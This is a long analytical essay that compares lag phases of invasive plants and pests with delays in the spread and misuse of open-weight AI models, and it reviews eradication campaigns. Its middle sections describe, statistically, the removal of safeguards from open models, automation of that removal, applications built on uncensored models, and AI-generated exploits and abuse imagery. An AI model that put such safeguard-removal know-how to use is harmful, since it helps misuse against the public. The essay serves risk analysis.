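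Sometimes a lag ends because the surroundings change. Kelly and colleagues report that heath banksia, an Australian shrub adapted to fire, stayed scarce in South Africa for more than 40 years until several fires set off a sudden increase. They also describe the collared dove, which lagged for about 200 years after reaching Turkey and Syria in the 16th century. Biologists attribute its later expansion to a changing climate and to the growth of farms and towns. The banksia case is more convincing because researchers can date the fires and check whether the increase followed them, while so much changes over 200 years that almost any explanation would fit the dove's expansion.

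A lag may also end because the plant reaches a more suitable place. Croton weed spent about 20 years in China before expanding across the south, then advanced 20 kilometres a year in favourable areas but less than 10 elsewhere. Robeck and colleagues tested this idea on 553 species with enough records from before and after the lag ended. For 81 percent of them, the average climate where collectors found the plant differed significantly between the two periods, and was usually colder in the later one. On average, 44 percent of the later records came from climates outside the range of the earlier ones.

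Purple star-thistle in Australia fits this pattern, since its early and late records come from quite different climates. Feathertop Rhodes grass also lagged in Australia but does not fit the pattern, because it later increased rapidly in the same climates where it had been scarce.

It is hard to tell cause from effect here, because any plant that spreads widely will reach new climates, whatever started the spread. To check for this, Robeck and colleagues split the records of species without a lag into an early and a late part and measured the climate shift between them. The shift was smaller than for species with a lag, which supports the idea that finding a better climate helps end the lag. However, the shift also shrank when there were more early records, so part of it may just reflect how little botanists knew about where the plant first grew.

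Finally, late detection can create an apparent lag or distort the length of a real one. If nobody notices the first escapes, the delay between planting and spread looks too long, which is Daehler's criticism of the older estimates. If nobody notices the arrival, the recorded lag is too short. Larkin calculated a lag of only 7 years for Siberian elm in northern Wisconsin and thought this implausible for a long-lived tree. He suggested "a probable lag before the lag", when the tree was growing there but nobody had yet collected it.

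### Sleeper weeds

A sleeper weed is an introduced plant that is still scarce but could become invasive later. Larkin points out that such a plant is easiest to remove when it is hardest to tell whether it will ever be a problem. Its lag becomes clear only in hindsight. When he repeated his analysis using only the first 50 years of records, about half of the data sets that had shown a lag no longer did.

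A plant's traits only weakly predict how long its lag will last. Larkin expected woody plants to have longer lags than herbs because they take longer to mature, but their lags were slightly shorter, at 42 years against 49, mainly because shrubs had short lags. His fullest model, which used traits, habitats and how each plant arrived, explained 34 percent of the variation in lag length, and it would probably do worse on plants he had not used to build it.

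Robeck and colleagues found that annual plants able to fertilise themselves were less likely to lag, and Sahara mustard, a self-fertilising annual, fits the pattern. But neither lifespan nor mating system predicted how long a lag would last. Across all nine regions, close relatives were no more alike in their lags than expected by chance. Kelly and colleagues found that length of pregnancy, climate, predators, competitors and hunting did not explain which of their mammal populations lagged or by how much.

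Because there is no way to spot sleepers, Larkin favours treating introduced plants as harmful until they are shown to be harmless. He also drew up a watch list of 52 species that had not yet begun to spread rapidly or had too few records to analyse. Some of the plants counted as harmless in tests of the weed questionnaire may belong on such a list.

Most scarce plants are probably not sleepers. Studies of lags usually start with species that have already spread and count how many were slow to do so. A land manager with a scarce plant needs to know what share of scarce plants will eventually spread. The Hawaiian checklist comes closest to providing that figure, and 89 percent of the ornamental species on it that had been present for more than 80 years were not weeds.

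By a rough calculation, 34 quiet years should reassure the manager by lowering the chance that a scarce plant will become an invader from 10 percent to about 2 percent. This assumes that 10 percent of newly established plants would become invaders, that 35 percent of those invaders have a prolonged lag, that half of these lags last longer than 34 years (the median that Robeck and colleagues found), and that all the other invaders are obvious by then. Under these assumptions, 17.5 percent of the invaders would still be hidden after 34 years.

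The calculation probably exaggerates this large drop, because even without a prolonged lag, an invader that doubles slowly could still be inconspicuous after 34 years. If Kowarik's delays for trees were typical, 34 quiet years would barely lower the risk. In the Manoa Valley, where every known pest had started within 22 years, the same wait would nearly eliminate it.

### A lag in an official forecast

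Regulators sometimes have to estimate the lag for a species that has not arrived. Bragard, Baptista and colleagues (2024) did this for an Asian moth whose caterpillars bore into aubergines, in *Pest risk assessment of Leucinodes orbonalis for the European Union*. They wrote it for the European Food Safety Authority, which advises the EU on plant pests. They defined the lag as the time from the first breeding population to when the moth's range expands at a steady rate. Their median estimate was 34.5 years, with a 90 percent range of 4.8 to 92.2 years. After that, they expected the moth to advance about 2.3 kilometres a year.

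The forecast depends heavily on the lag. If the moth barely moved during the lag and then spread at 2.3 kilometres a year, the median lag would put it about 36 kilometres from its starting point after 50 years. With the shortest lag in the range it would have travelled about 104 kilometres, and with the longest it would not have begun to spread. Stating the lag as a range also discourages officials from reading too much into an early lack of spread. These estimates give only about a 5 percent chance that the lag would end within the first five years, so officials could infer almost nothing about the next fifty years from five years without visible spread.

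The range is wide because the panel had little evidence. It relied on expert judgement, informed mainly by records of one related African moth that has lived in southern Spain since the 1950s. The second record of that moth came 17 years after the first and 196 kilometres away, and nobody knows whether the moth had spread that far or arrived separately. The panel named farming practices, natural enemies and the control of other pests as the main influences on the lag, but did not evaluate them.

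The lag did not change the panel's main conclusion. So few live moths reach suitable parts of Europe that the median estimate was one new breeding population every 7,000 years or more, and the panel did not calculate how well further control measures would work.

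## Evidence of delay after a model's release

Estimates of how long introduced plants take to start spreading vary so much partly because researchers measured different delays. Delays are also easy to confuse with AI models, where at least four matter and only three begin when a developer publishes the weights.

| Delay | Starts when | Ends when | Nearest equivalent for a plant |
|---|---|---|---|
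| Closed to open | A closed model first shows an ability | An open-weight model matches it | A weed spreads abroad, then arrives |
| Release to modified copies | A developer publishes the weights | Other people post derivatives | Planting to first seedlings |
| Release to everyday use | A developer publishes the weights | Ordinary people can run the model easily and cheaply | First escape to rapid spread |
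| Release to recorded harm | A developer publishes the weights | Somebody documents harm and links it to the model | Planting to a published record of damage |

### The gap between closed and open models

The most detailed estimate of the delay for hacking comes from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. AISI gave models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and also had them attack simulated networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models of February. On a long network attack, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous November. These results imply a gap of four to seven months, shorter than the gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because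 it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

Newer estimates are similar. In October, Barry estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. In December, AISI said the gap had "broadly held", because Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out about five months after Claude Mythos 5.

The gap looks smaller for general ability. The research group Epoch AI put it at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026 (*Open-weight models*). *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between the first time a publicly available closed model reached an open model's score and the release of the open model's weights. By this measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind.

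The choice of benchmark greatly affects these figures. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on benchmarks with public questions, but eight to ten months on private ones. One likely reason is that a model can score well on a public benchmark if its training data included the questions or close imitations of them. If so, public benchmarks make the gap look shorter than it is.

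The gap between closed and open models comes before introduction, when the open-weight model does not exist yet or its developer has not released it. This makes it a warning period rather than a lag phase, in which the plant is already in the country and a botanist could find it. The useful response is to prepare for an ability that will probably become widely available, much as a border official might prepare for a weed that has just overrun a neighbouring country.

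Anthropic tried to use the warning period in this way. In April 2026 it gave its closed model Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, which used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. About five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that an open-weight model could also build complete attacks by itself. They work for Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese company that made GLM-5.3, but the dates are easy to check.

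The warning is only useful to people who hear it and can act on it. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so a count that begins with public results can start late. Finding a software flaw also protects nobody until users install a fix, and four to seven months is a short time for a hospital or a water company to replace old systems.

### From release to modified copies

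People start changing a model almost as soon as they can download it. *Is Open Source the Future of AI?* (2025) tracked derivatives of models from Meta, Microsoft and Mistral that scored higher on benchmarks than the originals. It found that, after adjusting for the number of derivatives each model had, most of the useful improvements appeared within about a month of release.

Modification can also go on for much longer. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), which covered 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, traced 146 derivatives to one IBM model. They spanned five generations, each made by modifying models from the one before, and somebody could add a sixth years later.

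*Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025) counted the fine-tuned versions of each base model month by month from its release. A chart of these counts could reveal a model that people ignored for a year and then modified heavily. But the counts are cumulative, so they can mislead in the same way as running totals of herbarium specimens. The researchers also had to leave out some of the oldest models, such as GPT-2, because their Hugging Face pages date from March 2022, long after the models came out. These models have the longest histories, so they are the most likely to show a long delay.

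### Models with their safeguards removed

Most derivatives are harmless, so a count of all of them is a poor measure of risk. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted only those whose makers had deliberately removed the safeguards. The researchers searched Hugging Face for models published between January 2024 and early March 2026 and found 17,727 candidates, of which an AI classifier kept 12,360. Of these, 3,471 were models from which somebody had newly removed the safeguards, and 8,164 were repackaged copies of such models, mostly compressed to run on ordinary computers. The rest were merged models and harmful training data.

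At least 1,055 people or groups made the originals, and 61 percent of them published only one. Repackaging was much more concentrated, with three accounts responsible for 52 percent of the copies. These copies make the originals easier to use and harder to get rid of. Each original had an average of 2.4 copies, but one producer's 192 originals had about 1,800, or more than nine each. Everyone else's originals averaged fewer than two.

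For most of the period, removing safeguards took some knowledge of how a model works internally. In November 2025 somebody released software that automated the process. Producers published about 89 originals a month in the 22 months before that release and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. Over those later months, the number of producers rose from roughly 640 to 1,055.

10a Labs also searched GitHub, the main public site for sharing software, and found 1,643 applications built to use models without safeguards. People published about 30 of these a month in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. Growth sped up in mid-2025, months before anyone automated the removal of safeguards. Around the same time, distribution improved so that developers could install such a model with very little effort. Of the applications' instructions, 43 percent mention one easy distribution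 service, while 14 percent mention downloading directly from Hugging Face.

The classifier labeled a quarter of the applications explicitly malicious and the rest usable for either good or bad purposes. These figures don't measure harm, because publishing a hacking tool is different from using it on somebody. Most of the applications also attracted little interest. Together they had about 11,600 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, an average of about seven each.

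### Does this look like the end of a lag?

The rise in modified models resembles the spread of an introduced plant after a delay that ends when a missing pollinator or a suitable environment arrives. The base models were already public and people already knew how to remove their safeguards. People made more modified models soon after removing safeguards became easy.

The first month fits this explanation closely. In November 2025, 132 of the originals published were made with the new software. That was 55.5 percent of the month's total, so the total was about 238. The other 106 or so were made in older ways, only slightly more than the earlier average of 89, so almost all of the increase came from the new software. The evidence for early 2026 is less clear. The new software accounted for only 54 percent of new originals, and if that share held throughout the four and a half months, people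 were making about 155 a month in other ways. Either the older methods had also become more popular, or some models made with the new software weren't labeled as such.

A changed environment is a better comparison than a missing partner. A fig tree produces no seedlings without its wasp, but producers were already publishing almost three models a day before the job was automated.

The applications are weaker evidence of delay. They rose from 30 a month to about 165 over roughly 17 months, which is what steady doubling every seven months would produce, so the apparent delay may be only an inherent lag. 10a Labs dates the acceleration to mid-2025, but checking whether the growth rate changed would require plotting the monthly counts on a logarithmic scale.

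Another possible explanation for the rise in modified models is that producers had more base models to work with. Chinese companies in particular published many popular ones. The share of new repositories in the study that were based on Chinese models rose from 1 percent in early 2024 to 55 percent in the second quarter of 2025, then stayed between 43 and 51 percent. A wider choice of base models could explain gradual growth, but most of the shift to Chinese models had happened months before the jump in November.

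If Hugging Face and GitHub grew quickly, models without safeguards could also have become more numerous while making up the same share of all models. Dividing each month's count by all the models or applications published that month would correct for this growth, just as researchers correct herbarium records for collecting effort. Coding assistants also improved a lot in 2025, which made every kind of application easier to write, including these.

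The search method may exaggerate the growth as well. 10a Labs dated each model by when its maker published it, but could count only models still online when the researchers looked. Models from early 2024 had therefore had two years to disappear, compared with a few weeks for those from February 2026. One of the three biggest repackaging accounts, with 936 copies, vanished from Hugging Face after the researchers had collected their data, so anyone repeating the search now would miss those copies. However, such losses would make the counts rise gradually towards the present and would not produce a sudden jump in one month.

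The researchers found models mainly by searching for certain words, so they were more likely to find clearly labelled ones. If automation also led people to label their models more consistently, some of the jump would come from models becoming easier to find. No human checked a sample of the classifier's decisions, so its error rate is unknown.

None of this shows that any particular model had a lag phase. Biologists look for a lag in one species at a time, while these counts pool models of all ages. Output would have jumped just as much if people had used the new software only on models published the week before. One producer removed the safeguards from models in 72 families in 79 days, faster than developers launch new families, which hints that people also went back to older models. A proper test would be to plot the number of modified copies against the age of each base model and check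 whether the line steepens late.

### Easier and cheaper use

Most people may not be able to run a new open-weight model when it is released. They usually have to wait until someone compresses it, hardware gets cheaper, or a smaller model can do the same things.

On several general tests, the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card have reached the level that the best overall models had about a year or less earlier, according to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. Producers of models without safeguards favour small models. In the 10a Labs study, 41 percent of the models without safeguards had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, a size that runs on many laptops.

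Costs are falling too. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. The rate depends heavily on the measure used. *The Price of Progress* (2025) lists earlier estimates that range from about 3-fold a year on one mathematics test to 1,000-fold a year for some levels of performance.

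In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) used GLM-5.3 to study security fixes that the makers of the Firefox browser had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned the fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each. If that cost fell 13-fold a year, a similar attack would cost about $77 after one year and $6 after two. Attackers could then try almost anyone, not just the targets valuable enough to justify spending $1,000.

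Cost matters less for other kinds of misuse. Someone who wants a few pages of dangerous instructions needs very little computing power and can afford it on the day of release. Falling prices mainly make it easier to afford uses that take many attempts or run continuously, such as searching large programs for flaws or holding thousands of fraudulent conversations.

These estimates also compare the cheapest way to reach a given score at each date, which is often a newer model, so they don't track the price of running any one model. In AISI's July tests, on tasks that both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28. A 45-fold saving makes the ability more common but gives people a reason to drop the older model. Plants offer no good parallel, since a harmful trait does not usually take fewer resources to maintain after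 moving to another species.

### Abilities gained after release

An old model can also improve when new training methods appear. Meta published Llama 3.1 405B, then one of the strongest open-weight models, in July 2024. It answered most questions fairly directly. Two months later OpenAI introduced the first of its "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in many written steps before answering and are much better at mathematics and programming. Nobody testing Llama in July could have measured how well it would do after this kind of training, because the methods were not yet public.

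In February 2025, researchers on the s1 project showed that about 1,000 worked examples were enough to teach an existing model to reason. *Llama-Nemotron* (2025), published ten months after Llama's release, describes how the chip company Nvidia did something similar on a larger scale. Its engineers searched for a more efficient design, which cut the model from 405 billion parameters to 253 billion, and trained the smaller model to recover the performance it had lost. Then they trained it to reason, first on worked examples and later by trial and error with rewards for good answers. The resulting model outperformed other open models on a wide range of tests. Nvidia also published much of its training data, so others could reuse it.

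This shows the limits of the finding that people exhaust most improvements within a month. The finding covers only the improvements they knew how to make at the time. When somebody invents a new training method, people can apply it to every model they have already downloaded.

This is the closest example in the evidence on models to a lag that ends when a partner arrives. The weights had not changed since July 2024. But unlike a fig tree's wasp, a training method usually works on many models, so a new method can improve the latest open-weight models at least as much as the old ones and leave the old ones no more attractive than before.

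This is roughly what happened to Llama. In January 2025, DeepSeek had already published the weights of R1, a strong reasoning model that was much cheaper to run. Anyone who wanted an open reasoning model for a bad purpose could download R1, so Llama's latent ability added little risk. If DeepSeek and its competitors had kept their reasoning models closed, an improved Llama might have been the best open one available. Latent ability therefore matters most when developers stop publishing new models. If a government banned further releases because models had become too dangerous, the models already in circulation would keep improving for a while.

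Later training can improve a released model only so far, because it mostly draws out and builds on what the model learned in its initial training. Nobody knows what that limit is for a given model. Tampering test results therefore go out of date when better training methods appear, even if nobody changes the weights.

### Replacement by newer models

An introduced species can still spread after a lag of 40 years because no better version has replaced it. Most AI models are replaced sooner than that, so people may stop using a model before it has had time to cause delayed harm.

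*The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (2026) measured how quickly researchers adopt language models and then stop using them. Among open models, each later year of release was associated with a 27 percent shorter time to peak use and a 23 percent shorter lifespan. At that rate, if a typical open model from 2022 reached peak use after 12 months, one from 2024 would reach it in a little over six. Counting each family of models only once left the pattern about the same, so it isn't due only to companies replacing their own models.

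Scientists may switch to new models unusually quickly because reviewers will ask why they used an old one. Criminals don't face that pressure and might keep a working tool for years. In the 10a Labs study, one family of modified models accounted for 30 percent of the applications, largely because it was the easiest to install. Such convenience can keep a model in use after better ones appear.

If criminals abandon one model for a stronger one, the first model's developer has less to worry about, but the public is no safer. The likelihood of replacement is therefore a good reason to doubt that a particular old model will suddenly become important, but it gives little reason to expect less harm overall. The argument also depends on a steady supply of new open-weight models, which kept Llama's later abilities from mattering much.

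A long quiet period followed by a late boom therefore seems less likely for most models than for plants. The exceptions would be models that remain the best of their kind for years, either because nobody publishes a successor or because they do something few other developers work on, such as designing proteins.

### From release to recorded harm

To interpret a year without reported harm after a model's release, we need to know how long the first harm usually takes to occur and how much longer it takes for anyone to notice. Hardly any good data exist on either.

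*Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) explains why misuse of open-weight models is hard to trace, using the example of sexual images of children and of adults who did not consent. Once people download a model, its developer can't see how they use it and has to rely on download counts, public derivatives and whatever images turn up later. People who share abusive images rarely say how they made them. Some image models add a hidden watermark that identifies the model, but studies have reached different conclusions about whether further training removes it. Derivatives can also move from public sites to private forums, where researchers will not see them. One study the paper cites still found 35,000 add-on files on public sites that could produce sexual images of particular people.

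Modified open-weight models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, according to Bengio and colleagues. Dates from several organisations give a rough timeline for one model, Stable Diffusion. Stability AI published the image generator's weights on 22 August 2022. Almost 11 months later, on 18 July 2023, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds images of child sexual abuse and gets them taken down, announced the first AI-generated ones it had confirmed. Its analysts had identified them in May and June.

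Most of that time seems to have been a delay in detecting the abuse. Thorn, an American child-protection organisation, said in June 2023 that such images had become more common each month since the previous autumn. If they began to circulate between September and the end of November 2022, the abuse started at most about three months after the release, and another eight to ten months passed before the charity publicly confirmed it. Late detection may also have lengthened the lags reported for trees in Europe.

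Neither organisation traced the earliest images to Stable Diffusion, which weakens this timeline. Stable Diffusion is the most likely source, since the best-known alternatives at the time were closed services that filtered requests, but other tools may have produced some of the images. Thorn and the charity also examined different collections of images.

Later figures do not suggest a long lag either. Mai and colleagues cite a 26,385 percent increase in AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse between 2024 and 2025, to about 265 times the earlier number. Convincing video generators were still quite new, so the surge probably reflects new models more than delayed misuse of old ones.

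The delay between a model's release and any harm probably depends on how much work remains after someone has used the model. An abusive image is harmful as soon as somebody makes and shares it, so the longest delay for that kind of harm may be about three months. Breaking into a computer system also requires a target and some preparation. The rise in AI-assisted attacks reported in autumn 2026 came soon after GLM-5.3's release, but closed models had also improved, so the timing alone is weak evidence that the release caused the rise. Someone using a model to help make a biological weapon would still need materials, a laboratory and a good deal of practice, which could take years. Ten months without an incident would be fairly good evidence against some kinds of misuse if investigators were looking for them, but almost no evidence that nobody was trying to make a biological weapon.

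## What eradication campaigns show about early response

Discovering a problem late matters less if people can still remove its cause. Biologists and farm officials have often tried to eradicate introduced species. Among the campaigns researchers have compiled against plants, invertebrates and plant diseases, about half succeeded. Small infestations were the easiest to eradicate, but the evidence that speed itself helps is weaker than the term "rapid response" suggests.

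### From the first search to the last check

Early detection and rapid response has seven steps. People search the places where new species tend to turn up and report anything unusual to an office that can act. A specialist identifies the species. Officials assess how far it has spread and what harm it could do, decide whether to attempt eradication, and then pull, spray, poison or burn it. Afterwards they keep checking until they are confident that none remains. Failure at a single step can be enough to defeat the effort. For example, correctly identifying a species achieves little if nobody is allowed to enter the infested land.

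Nobody seems to have counted which step fails most often, but the evidence suggests it is the search. Pluess, Cannon and colleagues (2012) compiled 136 campaigns in *When are eradication campaigns successful?* Authorities reacted within a year in 74 percent of cases, yet half the campaigns failed, and campaigns against larger infestations were less likely to succeed. Many infestations were probably too big to eradicate by the time anyone acted. A lag phase can give searchers more time, but only if they look for the species while it is still scarce.

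Campaigns can also fail at the assessment stage. Officials need to find the outer edge of an infestation before they can plan a campaign, because any patch they miss will keep growing and start new ones.

### Why costs rise and the odds fall

Eradication is harder than ordinary pest control because a few survivors can undo all the earlier work. Panetta and Timmins, in *Evaluating the feasibility of eradication for terrestrial weed incursions*, say that eradication requires removing a weed faster than it increases, at every population density. Suppose the plants a crew misses triple in number before its next visit. A crew that removes 90 percent of the plants each time will find 30 percent as many on the next visit, while a crew that removes 60 percent will find 20 percent more. Removal rates tend to drop near the end because single seedlings are harder to find than dense thickets.

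A crew is also more likely to miss something in a larger infestation. If the crew has a 95 percent chance of finding any one patch, it has a 60 percent chance of finding all of ten patches and only an 8 percent chance of finding all of fifty. It must also search the whole area again each year, including the parts where it found nothing the year before. That is why the invasion curve shows costs rising while the chance of success falls.

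Rejmánek and Pitcairn's chapter in Veitch and Clout's *Turning the Tide* (2002), a collection of papers on eradication, covers 53 infestations of 18 weed species that the state of California tried to eradicate between 1972 and 2000. The state counted an infestation as eradicated after crews found no plants for three years in a row.

| Initial area (hectares) | Eradicated | Still in progress | Share eradicated | Average work hours, eradicated | Average work hours, in progress |
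|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.1 | 13 | 2 | 87% | 63 | 174 |
| 0.1 to 1 | 3 | 4 | 43% | 180 | 277 |
| 1.1 to 100 | 5 | 9 | 36% | 1,496 | 1,577 |
| 101 to 1,000 | 3 | 10 | 23% | 1,845 | 17,194 |
| Over 1,000 | 0 | 4 | 0% | none | 42,751 |

Rejmánek and Pitcairn concluded that professionals can usually eradicate infestations smaller than one hectare, had eradicated a quarter to a third of those between one and 1,000 hectares, and are very unlikely to eradicate larger ones with realistic resources. The first conclusion depends heavily on infestations smaller than a tenth of a hectare. Professionals had eradicated only three of the seven between a tenth of a hectare and one hectare.

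The researchers used a rate of $96 per work hour, which covers wages, transport, herbicide and equipment. At that rate, successful campaigns in the smallest group cost an average of about $6,000 each, while the ten unfinished campaigns between 101 and 1,000 hectares had already cost an average of about $1.65 million each.

The three successes above 100 hectares were easier than they sound. The table gives the area over which the plants were scattered, but crews had to treat less than one hectare in each case. The table may also somewhat understate the chances of eradicating large infestations, because some of the unfinished campaigns may have succeeded later.

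The 1,000-hectare limit isn't fixed either. Crews in Australia cleared kochia, a weed that had covered 3,277 hectares, from 98 percent of the properties where it was known to grow. This took 15,536 work hours, just over a third of the average for California's unfinished campaigns above 1,000 hectares. By contrast, after 45 years and more than $250 million, a campaign in North and South Carolina against the parasitic plant witchweed had reduced an infestation spread over 20,000 square kilometres to 2,800 lightly infested hectares, but had not eradicated it.

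### Does a faster start help?

Pluess and colleagues studied 136 eradication campaigns against 75 species in 26 countries. The campaigns dated from 1914 to 2009, and 49 percent succeeded. The study tested four common beliefs: that eradication works better when people start quickly, when the infestation is small, when they already have knowledge and a plan, and when the site is an island. In statistical models that accounted for repeated campaigns against the same species, only the size of the infestation had a clear effect. Even so, 32 percent of national campaigns succeeded, so large infestations could sometimes be eradicated.

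The same team then expanded its collection to 173 campaigns against 94 species. In *Which Factors Affect the Success or Failure of Eradication Campaigns*, Pluess, Jarošík and colleagues (2012) considered 29 possible influences using classification trees, the method Weber and colleagues had applied to Australia's border decisions. This time speed did matter, as campaigns were likely to succeed if they began within about four years of the species' arrival or detection and unlikely to succeed if they began later.

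In another of their trees, factors that managers can influence came first. This tree split the campaigns by infestation size at 4,905 hectares, with a success rate of 66.7 percent below that size and 32.5 percent above it. Among the larger infestations, campaigns that began within 11 months succeeded 46.6 percent of the time, compared with 15.2 percent for later ones. For the smaller infestations, the tree did not use speed, and success depended more on measures such as banning the movement of plants that might carry the pest.

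The two results conflict less than they appear to. The earlier models tested for a steady effect, in which each additional delay lowers the odds of eradication, while a decision tree can detect a sudden drop after four years. The earlier estimate also pointed towards delay being harmful, but it was too uncertain to rule out no effect. Three-quarters of campaigns started in the first year, so there were few slow ones to compare them with.

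Both studies measured delay crudely, from the species' arrival if the researchers knew that date and otherwise from its first detection. A pest that spread unseen for ten years could therefore be recorded as having a one-month delay if officials acted a month after finding it. This would hide some of the benefit of detecting pests early.

The four-year figure is a rough guide at best. The second study reused most of the first one's data, so it does not independently confirm it. Its tree of manageable factors correctly classified only about two-thirds of the campaigns that the researchers had left out when building it. The infested area was missing for 73 of the 173 campaigns, so the cut-off of 4,905 hectares is less precise than it looks.

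Both studies also counted campaigns still running in December 2009 as failures. Large infestations take longer to clear, so this rule probably overstates how much size reduces the chance of success.

### Infestations that nobody attacks

These records cover only infestations that officials chose to fight. California usually gives widespread weeds a rating that exempts them from state eradication, so the most hopeless cases are missing from Rejmánek and Pitcairn's table. The success rate for all infestations, including those nobody tried to remove, would be lower.

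Selection can also distort comparisons between campaigns. If officials attack a large infestation only when it looks unusually manageable, size will seem to matter less than it does. If they move fastest against the pests that spread fastest, quick campaigns will include more of the hardest targets, and speed will seem less useful than it is. Pluess and colleagues suspected a similar bias when campaigns involving several countries did better than national ones. Governments tend to cooperate against high-priority pests, which probably attract more money and commitment.

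Some of the smallest infestations would have died out on their own, as small founding populations often do, but they count as successful eradications because a crew pulled up the last few plants. Such cases may account for part of the high success rate below a tenth of a hectare.

### A success: mussels in Darwin

On 27 March 1999, divers from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, found black-striped mussels in Cullen Bay Marina in Darwin, northern Australia, at densities of up to 23,650 per square metre. The same divers had found none there six months earlier. The mussel is a close relative of the zebra mussel, which fouls water pipes in the United States, and it threatened a local pearl fishery worth A$40 million. Darwin's tides can rise and fall by eight metres, so the city's marinas sit behind double lock gates that keep their water level steady.

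The Northern Territory government initially lacked the legal power to respond. Three days after the discovery, its cabinet held a special meeting, amended the fisheries law and approved the money. Within two more days, just before the Easter holidays, officials had quarantined three marinas despite pressure from boat owners and tourism businesses to limit the response.

Nobody knew what would kill this species in a marina. Chlorine works against zebra mussels, so officials had hundreds of tonnes of it shipped to Darwin while researchers tested several chemicals on the mussels in beakers. Bax and colleagues report in *Turning the Tide* that even the strongest chlorine solution took 90 hours to kill them all, while copper sulphate took 38. The team then tried copper sulphate in the smallest marina, and three days later divers found only dead mussels.

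In Cullen Bay, three days of chlorine killed 38 percent of the mussels that researchers had hung in cages to monitor progress. Crews then added copper sulphate, and within three more days all the caged mussels were dead. Across the three marinas, crews used 187 tonnes of liquid chlorine bleach and 7.5 tonnes of copper sulphate. The chemicals killed other marine life too, but Bax and colleagues considered the loss minor because the marinas were artificial and already polluted.

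The last check nearly missed surviving mussels. On 12 April divers found no live mussels at their monitoring sites, and officials let some cleaned boats leave. Four days later, workers found live mussels on a boat that had come out of Cullen Bay. Officials closed the marinas again, and divers collected several hundred thousand dead mussels and found two live ones among them. Crews treated those spots again, the marinas reopened on 23 April, and a year of monitoring found no more.

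Boats could also spread the mussel, since young mussels can breed within a month and 197 exposed boats had already put to sea. Those most likely to do so included 57 fishing vessels that had joined a prawn fleet, which would later scatter to ports across northern Australia. These vessels were much easier to trace than yachts because they carried satellite trackers, so the fisheries authority could contact them and keep the fleet at sea until divers had inspected all 57. None had the mussel.

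The campaign involved more than 280 people and cost at least A$2.2 million, not counting their wages. Cullen Bay held an enormous number of mussels by the time anyone noticed, but the campaign still succeeded, largely because the mussels were confined to places that people could close and poison. Bax and colleagues call this lucky, and think that containing the mussel in the open harbour might have been impossible.

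### A failure: myrtle rust

Myrtle rust is a South American fungus that attacks the myrtle family, which includes eucalypts and tea trees and dominates much of Australia's vegetation. Plant scientists had feared its arrival for more than a decade, and Australia had a national response plan from 2007 and one for nurseries from 2009. A grower at a nursery on the coast north of Sydney noticed the disease in mid-March 2010, and specialists confirmed it on 23 April.

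A week later, a group of government and industry leaders judged the rust impossible to eradicate because its spores had probably spread. By then, inspectors had found it on only two properties and not in bushland, according to the Invasive Species Council's *Myrtle rust* (2017). The group changed its mind on 2 July, after criticism and further surveys, and agreed to suppress the rust, with eradication as a long-term goal.

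By mid-August inspectors knew of only four infected properties. In late October they found the rust in bushland, and by early December they had counted 127 infected premises. The Queensland nursery industry's *Myrtle Rust Management Plan 2012* (NGIQ, 2012) gives a higher count of more than 140 by November. Officials ended the campaign on 22 December, and five days later the rust turned up in Queensland.

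Howard, Findlay and Grant, who worked for the Australian government, put the cost of the attempt at A$3.53 million in *Australia's transition to management of myrtle rust* (2015). Their short account says the national effort began "soon after" the discovery and does not mention the reversal. The Invasive Species Council, which campaigns for stricter controls, argues that the early decision may have wasted about six months in which to act, because the rust was spreading only on infected plants and people until the weather began to favour it late in the year.

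The low count in August supports the council's view, but it does not prove that an immediate campaign would have worked. The rust had probably been in Australia for several months before anyone found it, and nurseries kept moving infected plants after specialists identified it. Inspectors may also have missed light infections during the cooler months. The officials who gave up in April could have been right that eradication would fail, but they decided before anyone knew how far the rust had spread.

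The funding rules made that decision more consequential. Under Australia's agreement on plant emergencies, governments and industries share the cost of a response only while it aims at eradication. Howard and colleagues explain that once the leaders judge eradication unfeasible or not worth the cost, the emergency response stops and the affected states and industries have to manage the pest themselves. Deciding too hastily that eradication is impossible can therefore help make it impossible. By 2017, more than 350 native species were known to be susceptible to the rust, and some faced possible extinction.

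### Conditions for success

The standard requirements that Clout and Veitch set out include proper planning, a commitment to finish, putting the entire population at risk and preventing re-invasion. In practice, campaigns have depended on five conditions, which also provide a way to judge whether anyone could recall a published model:

- a bounded area
- a way to find every individual
- legal authority to act on private property
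- money ready in advance
- no re-entry

Confinement to a bounded area is the predictor of successful eradication with the best statistical support. In the larger collection compiled by Pluess and colleagues, 91.7 percent of campaigns confined to greenhouses and other indoor sites succeeded. Islands had no such advantage in either of the team's studies, probably because a pest can spread across an island as easily as across the same area of mainland. But in one database of island campaigns against rats and other vertebrates, 784 succeeded and 88 failed.

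Finding every individual is easier for some species than others. Mussels cling to hard surfaces that divers can inspect, although two survivors escaped the first check in Cullen Bay. Nobody can search a forest for fungal spores. Many weeds leave seeds in the soil that sprout years later, so a site can look clean while live seeds remain.

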